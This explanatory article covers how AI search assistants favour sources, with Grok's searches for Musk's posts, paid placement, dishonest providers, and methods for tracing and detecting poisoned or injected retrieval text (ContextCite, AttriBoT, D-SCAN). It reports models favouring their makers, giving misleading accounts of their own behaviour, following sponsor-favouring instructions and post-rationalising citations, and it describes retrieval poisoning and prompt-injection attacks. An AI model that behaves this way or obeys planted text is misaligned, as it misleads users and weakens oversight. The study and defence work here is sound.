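The Decoder reports that by 13 July xAI had written in a prompt comment that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was coming. Two days later the company added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

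Another new rule required Grok to distrust third-party sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for information on these subjects. xAI later added "even when asked". The rule was still in the Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View*, a September 2025 paper on auditing models for bias.

This rule prevents the surname problem, but it also favours a source, because a user who asks how Grok behaves gets the model's own account without reports such as Willison's. That account can be misleading. For example, when AFP asked whether Grok had instructions to consult Musk, Grok replied that doing so was not "a default or mandated step". This reply matches the published prompt, but a user would not have learned from it that Grok often ran such searches anyway.

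There seem to be no reports of the same searches since the changes. Later complaints are about Grok's answers. Months after the changes, Grok told some users that Musk ranked above Isaac Newton and Jesus, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" for some of its controversial answers, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*.

A better test of favouritism comes from Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked for comments using 25 prompt templates. Other models then scored how favourable each reply was. The researchers fitted the scores with

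Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θ·χ + ε

where μ is the overall average, ε is random error, and α, β, γ and ν allow for differences between models, stories, judges and templates. The term χ is ½ when a story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it is about another company. That makes θ the extra favour that a company's models show their maker. It would be 1 if they always defended their maker and always condemned the others.

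The estimate was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect. For each of the four companies with an effect, the newest model was the least biased, although newer models may also be better at detecting tests.

One of the stories was about Grok's searches for Musk's posts. Grok 4.3 called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" and advised the user to change nothing. Finke and Casper chose this reply because it was unusually favourable. The experiment supplied every story in the prompt, so it measures how models treat a critical source once they have it, not whether they would have searched for it.

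### Accident or policy?

Nobody outside xAI knows whether anyone wanted Grok to follow Musk. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended, and three facts support him: the known instructions called for the opposite, a small change of wording could stop the behaviour, and xAI disowned it within four days of the release.

However, the explanation comes from the company itself, and a published prompt is incomplete evidence. Grok's account of its antisemitic posts that month quoted an instruction that Willison could not find in xAI's published prompt history. Training can also produce a preference that does not appear in any prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had complained about Grok "parroting legacy media", but there is no evidence that xAI trained the model to prefer Musk's posts instead.

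Timoneda (2026) writes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that outsiders usually can't tell whether an assistant's political behaviour comes from training, the system prompt or filters added afterwards, because companies disclose only part of this information. In Timoneda's tests, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

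An incident five months earlier left clearer evidence. In February 2025 someone at xAI added an instruction that made Grok ignore sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the chief engineer said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. In this case a person had written the preference into Grok's prompt, where users could read it.

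### Paid placement

Advertising gives a provider a financial reason to favour a source. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence answers and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. It chooses adverts by the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to adverts, and keeps them away from health and politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged not to accept money to influence an answer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

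Some outside evidence on this promise comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Its *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) draws on ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial questions. Search Engine Land reports that only 3.63% of the advertisers were also cited in the answer above their advert, and 4.44% of answers mentioned the advertiser's brand.

These figures show that buying an advert doesn't secure a company a place in the answer. They can't rule out a small effect, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised. A stronger test would compare answers to the same questions before and after a company starts to pay.

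Anthropic has run a campaign promising that Claude will carry no adverts, while Microsoft's Copilot had them before ChatGPT did, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Fortune reported that Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Such payments would remove the separation that OpenAI promises.

Most models would probably follow a provider's instructions to favour a source. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 23 leading models, in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most of the models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

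### Preferred publishers and the need to rank

Advertisers pay the provider, but AI companies also pay some publishers for the right to use their articles. A licence can favour a newspaper even if nobody adjusts the ranking, because the system can retrieve that newspaper's full articles while a rival's may be missing from the index. Ownership can have a similar effect, and may have done so in the Chinese AI search services that often cited their owners' sites.

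Users can also favour sources, through Google's preferred sources feature. Axios (2025), for instance, invites readers of *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* to add the site to their preferred sources. This preference is open, and the person who gets the results chose it.

Providers can fairly reply that they have to rank sources somehow. Ranking by similarity alone would help scammers who write pages to match likely questions. Favouring a health authority over an anonymous supplement seller protects users. Even xAI's instruction to represent all parties is a preference about sources. Musk's posts can also be good evidence, for example about SpaceX's plans for Mars.

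A hospital can tell patients that its assistant answers from the hospital's own guidelines without weakening the advice. But if Grok's one-word answer had been labelled "based on the owner's posts", many people would have read it differently.

### A dishonest search provider

A provider could also set out to deceive. In *Manipulating Prompts and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM Service Providers*, Kuppa, Nicholls and Le-Khac (2024) simulated a search service that adds its own content to the results before the model reads them.

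The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer 70 questions in seven categories, with citations. They then reworded the provider's content to seem more authoritative, partly by adding statistics, which could be invented. The content's average citation score rose from about 10 to 24. The score rose in six of the seven categories, in one case from 0 to 33, and fell slightly in the other.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret. The paper defines the score as a percentage change in citations but lists separate before and after values, and the 37% increase in its conclusion doesn't follow from them. The model is also old, and the score counts only citations, not changes in the answer. Still, the experiment shows that a provider can alter what a model cites without changing the model.

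Kuppa and colleagues also tested a method in which the provider adds information to the model's internal activity while it runs. They used it to make a small model's writing more authoritative, with moderate success. This method leaves no document in the context to find.

### What a user can check

Without the list of searches, Willison would have seen only Grok's one-word answer, "Israel", and could not have connected it with Musk. The searches are also better evidence than the reasoning displayed around them, because they record what the system did, whereas Jeripity Venkata found that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to its decisions. A user who can see the searches can check them for names that the question didn't mention, then reword the question and run it again.

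Users can read an advert's label, and OpenAI offers an explanation of why a particular advert appeared. Checking whether payment affected the answer is harder. Someone could compare a free account with a paid one that has no adverts, but one comparison would prove little because recommendations can change when a request is repeated. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that this happened often.

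If the operator's instructions favour a sponsor, asking the model for a comparison table can help. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a request of about 30 tokens defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But a table can only compare options in the model's context, so it wouldn't reveal a cheaper flight that the provider had left out of the search results.

The same limit applies to preferred publishers and dishonest providers. A user can open each citation and check that the page supports the claim, which may expose text that the provider altered on the way to the model, but they can't do this for a source that is missing. Comparing two services gives only weak evidence that anyone excluded a publisher, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini had no websites in common in 76.7% of comparisons.

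Outside auditors often test models through an API, the connection programmers use, but the API and the chatbot showed largely different sources for the same question. On average, they shared 12.0% of websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. An audit of the API could therefore miss a preference that affects everyone who uses the chatbot.

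## Removing sources to see which one the answer depends on

An assistant can cite a reliable source for an answer that depended on a different one. Suppose it receives a kettle's instruction manual, the seller's page and a buyer's guide, then answers that the kettle is safe and cites the manual. The manual does state that the kettle meets the safety standard, but the answer may have depended on the seller's page.

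In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues at MIT described a way to find the text in the context that caused an answer, a task they named context attribution. Their method repeatedly removes parts of the context, measures how much less likely the original answer becomes, and scores each part.

### Supporting an answer and causing it

Corroborative attribution finds the sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution finds the sources that caused the model to make it. These are often the same sources, but they differ when a model misreads a sentence, because one source caused the error and no source supports it. They also differ when a model answers from its training and then finds a page that agrees.

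Developers train or prompt models to cite pages that support their statements, and usually grade the citations on that basis. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the idea that the cited page also influenced the answer as an unverified assumption. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer first and then looks for a document to attach to it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. It also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. The agents did no better than the model they were built from, and one did slightly worse.

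Asking a model what influenced it is not a reliable substitute for removing sources. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed single words from a model's context and identified those whose removal changed its prediction of the next word. They then asked the same model whether removing each of these words would make a difference. Two Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of the words, depending on the model and the question set, and two Gemma models for 11% to 46%. Many of the words were as trivial as "and", so models may be better at judging the influence of whole documents.

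### Removing one source at a time

The simplest form of attribution removes each source in turn, and researchers call it leave-one-out. Let R be the model's original answer, Q the question, C the full context and sᵢ one source. The score of that source is

log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

The software keeps the original answer fixed and calculates the probability the model assigns to it with the source missing, rather than generating a new answer. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which a developer running an open model has but a chatbot's users normally don't.

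In the kettle example, A is the manual, B is the seller's page and C is the buyer's guide. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Sources in the prompt | Probability of "yes, it is safe" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | – |
| Without A | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without B | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Without C | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The answer is three times as likely with the seller's page as without it, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10. Removing the manual, which the model cited, makes almost no difference.

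For n sources, leave-one-out requires n + 1 runs of the model, including one with the full context. This is practical for three web pages, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to score single sentences. The Wikipedia articles in one of their datasets averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

### Random subsets and a simple model

ContextCite reduces the number of runs by removing many sources at once:

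1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a few dozen shortened versions of the context, including each source with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate the probability p of the original answer for each version, and convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sources present, and use its weights as the scores.

The linear model is

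logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was not, wᵢ is the score of source i, and b is a constant. The logit is easier to predict with a sum than the probability itself, because a sum can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It is also why the method needs so few runs. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number.

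In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 runs, ContextCite found two sentences that were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, so ContextCite's linear model described the answer well.

The method can also score one sentence of a long answer, by measuring the probability of that sentence given the text before it. This can hide a source's influence. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the page with the birth date may barely change the second sentence's probability. Removal can also change the meaning of the text that remains. In another example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes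 visits San Francisco. If the software removes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### How well the scores predict a removal

If a method has found the right sources, removing them should make the answer much less likely. The main test is therefore the top-k log-probability drop:

log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the k highest-scoring sources, Q)

Here k is the number of sources removed, not the number of chunks retrieved. A method that ranked the seller's page first would get a top-1 drop of 1.10, and one that ranked the manual first would get 0.02. A second test, the linear datamodeling score, removes random sets of sources and checks whether the method predicts which removals lower the answer's probability most. This score is a rank correlation, so a perfect method would get 1.

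Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions or news articles to summarise. With 32 runs per answer, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that needed less computation. One of those three, which added up the model's attention to each source, came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3.

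A later comparison, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026), found broadly similar results. ContextCite's datamodeling scores were 0.87 to 0.97 on the same three datasets with Llama-3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, however, a fast version of leave-one-out found single sources whose removal did more damage. Trinh and colleagues also point out that these tests favour methods built on the same idea. ContextCite learns to predict the effects of random removals, and the datamodeling score measures how well it does this.

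### What a copy does to the scores

Now suppose the seller has published the same page on two websites, and the retriever returns both copies. If the software removes one, the model can still read the other.

| Sources removed | Probability of "yes, it is safe" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| A, the manual | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| First copy of B | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Second copy of B | 0.89 | 0.01 |
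| Both copies of B | 0.30 | 1.10 |

Leave-one-out now ranks the harmless manual above both copies of the page that produced the answer. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one source, but the procedure never removes both copies together, so it misses the drop of 1.10.

Random subsets do better, because about a quarter of them contain neither copy. Removing both copies of the seller's claim lowers the answer's logit by about 3.04. Each copy matters only when the other is absent, which happens half the time, so ContextCite would give each a weight of about 1.52. The manual's weight would be about 0.20, so both copies would still rank above it.

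That advantage shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With five copies, each matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one subset out of 16. The weight of each copy falls to about 0.19, slightly below the manual's. In 32 random subsets, all five copies would be missing together only once on average. Five is also the number of texts that PoisonedRAG plants for each question. (These figures assume that the manual's effect is the same in every subset, and ignore LASSO's shrinking of the weights.)

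Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this problem. They suggest setting aside a few of the shortened contexts to check whether the linear model predicts them correctly. A bad fit would show that the scores may be unreliable, though it wouldn't identify the copies.

Someone could instead merge copies into one source before scoring, so that the software removes them together. Ordinary software can merge exact copies, but Metales and colleagues found that it misses thorough rewrites.

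Other methods search for groups of sources directly. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for the smallest set of sources whose removal changes the answer. It tries single sources first, then pairs, then groups of three. Removing either copy of the seller's page alone would not change the answer, but removing both probably would. The number of groups grows quickly with their size, as 50 sources form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The tool therefore starts with the groups that seem most relevant and stops after a set number of attempts.

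RAGE can also reorder the sources. In one demonstration, a user asked which of Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal was the best tennis player. The model chose Federer, and the tool traced this to the first document, which ranked players by matches won. Moving that document to the second position changed the answer to Djokovic. An attribution score can therefore depend on a source's position in the prompt as well as its content.

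*TracLLM* (2025) considers reversing leave-one-out by giving the model one source at a time and measuring how probable the original answer is from that source alone. Each copy of the seller's page would then get a high score, however many copies there were. But this test would miss a false claim that an attacker had split across two texts.

Standard tests may understate how often copies of a fact cause removal to fail. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a method that builds test questions by masking parts of a page and discarding ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of the questions whose key fact appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose key fact appeared more than once. A test built this way would contain relatively few of the cases in which removal fails.

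### Finding an injected instruction

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether ContextCite could expose attacks that used injected instructions rather than false claims. Some of the instructions were handwritten, and others were strings of odd characters that a computer had optimised to control the model. If an attack changes the answer, the planted sentence should get a high score, so a person can inspect the few highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole article.

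The paper reports that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time for both kinds of attack. The detailed results in its appendix vary more.

| Model and attack | Cases | Injection ranked first | Injection in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimised | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised | 91 | 99% | 100% |

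The success rate across all 133 cases is about 95%, mainly because the Llama test was the largest and most successful. The 22 optimised attacks on Phi-3 were the only ones that worked out of 1,000 attempts, or about 2%.

ContextCite did less well when the attack changed only a small part of the answer. In one example, the injected sentence was an instruction to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese player. The model wrote a mostly ordinary answer with a false reference to 10-ball, and ContextCite ranked the injected sentence in the top three but not first. Scoring only the sentence that mentions 10-ball might have worked better, because the rest of the answer did not depend on the attack.

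Many of the other injections should be easier to trace than a planted claim. An instruction that makes the model refuse to answer changes the whole reply, and no honest source would do that. A false date for the end of a recall may change only a few words, and several planted pages may repeat it. *TracLLM* covers both planted false claims and injections, with 50 retrieved texts for each question. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention to trace both.

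### Making leave-one-out cheaper

ContextCite needs at least 32 runs of the model for each answer, which is a lot of computation for a service that handles millions of questions. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) instead uses three main shortcuts to reduce the computation that leave-one-out needs.

The first is to reuse calculations. If the software removes the tenth sentence, the model's work on the first nine stays the same, so the software doesn't need to repeat it. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the process about 1.6 times as fast.

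The second shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects, and the correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA.

Scoring sources with a smaller model saves the most computation. The large model writes the answer, and a small model from the same family then calculates how probable that answer is as sources are removed. For answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. A system can also use the small model to discard unimportant sources and the large one to score the rest.

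Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Scoring an answer's sources could then take about a thirtieth of the time it takes to write the answer, which is fast enough for a company to check every reply.

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so it has the same problem with copies. Its shortcut of testing whole paragraphs first could make the problem worse. If two paragraphs contain the same planted claim, removing either one has little effect on the answer, so the software may discard both before it tests any of their sentences.

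### When the model already knew the answer

A model's memory can act like another copy of a document. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a programming manual that correctly says a command works in an older version of a software library. If the model learned this in training, removing the manual doesn't change the answer, so the manual gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

To study this under controlled conditions, Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they then built a context with three passages from that collection and three from texts left out of this training. They applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM.

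The further training changed which passages the methods ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also used the scores to label each passage as familiar from training or new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the four methods was designed to produce such labels, so the researchers had to add a rule that converted scores into labels. But they also tried every cut-off on two of the models, and the results stayed close to chance.

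Overlap between passages complicated removal tests even before this training. In one comparison, Qwen3-32B got the full benefit of the context when given only the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest. But removing those three from the full context reduced that benefit by only 44%, because the other passages supplied much of the same information.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that removal methods are similarly weak at telling whether a claim came from the context or from memory. On its measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing the whole context scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which the researchers ran on only one model, scored 0.51 even with 64 random removals per claim.

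A low score can therefore mean that a source was irrelevant, that another source repeated it, or that the model had already learned its contents in training. The last explanation is less likely for a planted falsehood, because the model would rarely give the same false answer without the source. If a page names Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive and the model learned otherwise, removing the page should change the answer sharply. An accurate page that names Sam Altman may score near zero. For familiar facts, attribution should be better at detecting a false source that changed the answer than at identifying a true source that supported it.

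### A guaranteed limit on the error

AttriBoT's shortcuts worked well in tests but come with no guarantee of accuracy. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues at Google and Yale published a method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* and proved that it can estimate all the leave-one-out values to within a chosen error if the model meets a condition called stability.

The method gives each source a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and φ(w) is the log-probability of the answer at weights w. Ordinary leave-one-out sets one weight to 1 at a time and runs the model again for each source. Liaw and colleagues instead measure the first and second derivatives of φ at the full context, along random directions that change all the weights together. From these measurements, they estimate how φ would change if any single source were removed.

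Stability means that the finer corrections in this calculation shrink fast enough to ignore after the first few. For an error proportional to ε, the number of calls to the model grows no faster than

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. The length of the context does not appear in the formula, so a prompt of 10,000 sources needs no more calls than one of 1,000. The researchers also proved that no method limited to the same kinds of measurement can do substantially better. However, each call takes more computation than an ordinary run of the model.

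The experiment tested the theory only on a small scale. It used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 short passages, one of which described a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated. The researchers calculated exactly the effect of removing that passage, and used the new method only for the other 11, which were irrelevant to the question. They describe the test as a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages, removing each in turn may be faster than the new method. The corrections shrank as the theory requires, but one small prompt can't establish that large models are stable on long prompts.

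The guarantee covers the accuracy of the leave-one-out values, but accurate values may not be useful. For example, if the sources included two copies of the seller's page, the method would reliably estimate a value of 0.01 for each.

### Removing facts from a knowledge graph

The same approach works when a system retrieves from a knowledge graph instead of passages. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE* (Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that removes random groups of facts from the graph, where each fact is two entities and the relation between them. The model writes a new answer for each reduced graph, and KG-SMILE measures how similar that answer is to the original. A linear model then scores each part of the graph, and KG-SMILE colours the entities and relations by importance. Because KG-SMILE compares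 finished answers, it doesn't need the model's probabilities and could also work with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

The researchers tested it on ten questions about a medical graph on diabetes, using 20 reduced graphs at a time. They marked the entities the tool should highlight for each question and compared these with its scores. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.88 with the model's randomness switched off and 0.74 with it turned up. With randomness on, the model may word its answer differently even when the graph hasn't changed, which makes the effect of a removal harder to see.

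This small test measures whether the highlighted entities were relevant, not whether they caused the answer. The paper also reports that the linear model fitted its data almost perfectly, but with only 20 observations, that may just mean the model had enough adjustable weights to fit any data.

### Influence is not guilt

A high score doesn't show that a source is false. A genuine recall notice and a false page stating that the recall had ended could each reverse the model's answer, and would then get similar scores.

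In the test of optimised attacks, Phi-3 refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, a place in New York State. ContextCite appeared to make a mistake when it scored a genuine sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, higher than the injected text. But Phi-3 also refused without the injection, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause. An investigator who treated the top-scoring sentence as an attack would have mistaken part of the original article for injected text.

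Deciding whether an influential source is false therefore takes a second judgement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested one kind of check by giving Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources and asking whether its earlier answer followed from them. This predicted whether the answer was correct better than showing the model the whole context again. The check can catch an answer that misreads its sources, but not a planted claim that the model read correctly, because a page naming Tim Cook as chief executive fully supports the answer "Tim Cook".

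That requires looking beyond the page, for example by asking the manufacturer whether the recall has ended. Attribution makes this practical by narrowing 98 sentences to two or three. When a user has already established that an answer is wrong, a high score is much stronger evidence against a source, and an investigator can search the database for the text that caused the error and any similar texts.

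## Reading the model's attention for signs of a planted source

Removal tests need extra runs of the model. A detector could avoid those runs by using values the model already computes, and attention weights are an obvious candidate. As a language model writes each token, it gives a weight to every earlier token in its context. The higher an earlier token's weight, the more it contributes to what the model writes next.

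*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces D-SCAN, a detector that checks whether the model's attention is concentrated on one or two of the retrieved documents.

### Poisoned answers are more confident

Many tools for catching false answers assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. Ren and colleagues checked this on Llama-3.1-8B by measuring the average probability it gave to the tokens of its own answer:

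P_mean = (1/T) · Σₜ P(yₜ | X and the answer so far)

Here yₜ is the t-th of the answer's T tokens, and X is the retrieved text. Poisoned answers had a higher average than clean ones and varied less. When the model answered each question ten times with some randomness, the poisoned answers were also more alike. A filter that flags uncertain or inconsistent answers would therefore tend to pass the poisoned ones.

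This is probably because the planted texts stated their answers outright, while answering these multi-hop questions correctly required facts from several genuine documents. High confidence may just mean that the answer was easy to find in the text.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, found a similar pattern in how answers are worded, using 100 questions and a hand rating of assertiveness from 0 to 2. When all the retrieved passages were false, the wrong answers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B scored about 1.6 points higher than their wrong answers from clean passages. The gap may be so large because many of the wrong answers from clean passages were hedged replies that failed to give the correct fact.

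Asking the model to rate its confidence may work slightly better. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a test in which a model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave the top rating to 95% of its answers from a clean database and 75% of those from a poisoned one. The drop is informative, but a filter that accepted every top-rated answer would still have passed three-quarters of the answers from the poisoned database.

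### Measuring how attention is spread

D-SCAN adds up the attention that each document receives while the model writes, then divides by the document's length so that long documents don't score higher just for being long. For document k, with L_k tokens, the attention density is

Attn(D_k) = (1/L_k) · Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ

where αₜⱼ is the weight that the model gives to the document's token j when it writes token t of the answer. Dividing each density by the total for all K documents gives shares w₁ to w_K, which add up to 1. The document entropy is

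H = −Σₖ wₖ · ln wₖ

Entropy is highest when attention is spread equally across the documents and falls towards zero as attention concentrates on one. The table shows three ways of dividing attention among five documents.

| Shares of attention | Document entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 for each document | 1.61 |
| 0.40 for two documents, 0.067 for each of the others | 1.27 |
| 0.80 for one document, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.78 |

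Ren and colleagues found that entropy was significantly lower for poisoned answers, because the planted documents took a disproportionate share of the attention. They call this attention collapse.

Entropy may not reveal an attack that fills all five places with similar texts, as PoisonedRAG often does. The attention shares may then be nearly equal and the entropy close to 1.61, the same as for five genuine documents.

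D-SCAN feeds several measures of attention, including entropy, variance and density, into a simple classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples. Some measures describe how attention is spread across documents, and others describe how it is spread across individual tokens.

### The test on multi-hop questions

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and multi-hop questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each question, the researchers retrieved five documents from Wikipedia. They also made a poisoned version by replacing two of the five with PoisonedRAG texts, so half of the test cases were poisoned.

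The table gives each detector's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned case higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The last four rows are language models that were asked to detect the poisoning without being trained for the task.

| Detector | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
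|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ReDeEP | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B as judge | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

D-SCAN came first on all three sets, but its figures combine ten answers to each question. With a single answer, which is what a working service would normally have, its AUC was 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88.

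The small Qwen judge also came closer to D-SCAN on F1 than its AUC suggests. F1 combines the share of poisoned cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. D-SCAN, a trained detector with access to the attention weights, scored 0.86, 0.78 and 0.84, while Qwen2.5-7B, which only read the text, scored 0.85, 0.76 and 0.83.

D-SCAN could also detect planted documents when the attack failed to change the answer, although it did better when the attack succeeded. This helps the owner of a database remove a planted text before it changes someone else's answer. It also means that an alarm doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

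### Other signals inside the model

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers from activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer. It records them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. A trained neural network then compares them with stored examples from correct and poisoned answers, and gives the new answer the label of the nearest example.

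In tests by its developers, Tan and colleagues, RevPRAG caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged roughly 1% of correct ones. It did much worse in the D-SCAN comparison, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75. One possible reason is that the developers trained it on clear cases, in which the model gave either the correct answer from accurate text or the attacker's answer from planted text, while the D-SCAN test also included failed attacks.

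Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) designed *ReDeEP* to catch answers that depart from accurate documents. These errors tend to occur when the model relies too little on the retrieved text and too much on what it learned in training, so ReDeEP estimates its reliance on each separately. Poisoned answers, by contrast, usually occur because the model follows its documents too faithfully. ReDeEP still beat RevPRAG on all three question sets, perhaps because unusually heavy use of the context is itself a sign of poisoning.

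Attribution graphs, the most detailed method, trace how each token influences others from layer to layer until the model produces its answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, found that in Llama-3-8B, wrong answers came from shorter chains of influence, concentrated on fewer tokens, than correct answers did. A classifier trained on these graphs was 11.53% more accurate on average than the model itself at judging whether the model's answer was right.

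| Method | What it reads | What it needs besides access to the model's internals | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN | Attention to each document and token | A simple classifier and labelled examples | Planted text in the context |
| RevPRAG | Activations at the end of the prompt | A neural network and labelled examples | Answers that planted text caused |
| ReDeEP | Use of the context and of trained knowledge | Labelled examples | Answers that depart from accurate documents |
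| Attribution graphs | Paths of influence between tokens | Extra trained components to trace the paths, and a graph classifier | Wrong answers of any kind |

Guo and colleagues did not plant any sources, so the errors they studied were ordinary ones. If influence is also concentrated when a model makes ordinary errors, concentrated attention alone can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary error.

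### A clue in the word count

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. They found that the planted documents in the D-SCAN test were also longer than the clean ones, running from 119 to 162 words, while every clean document was 100 words long. Word count alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.999.

D-SCAN scored well below that, so it was evidently not just counting words. But attention density depends on length by definition, and length may have helped in ways the test can't detect. A fair test would use planted and clean documents of the same length.

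Kumar and Sahaym also show why a good AUC can be misleading. AUC measures whether poisoned cases tend to score higher than clean ones, but a working detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. They built a detector that caught every planted text in a medical collection. After they removed the difference in length between planted and clean texts, its AUC was still 0.953, but at the old threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted texts. Even with the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, it missed 32%.

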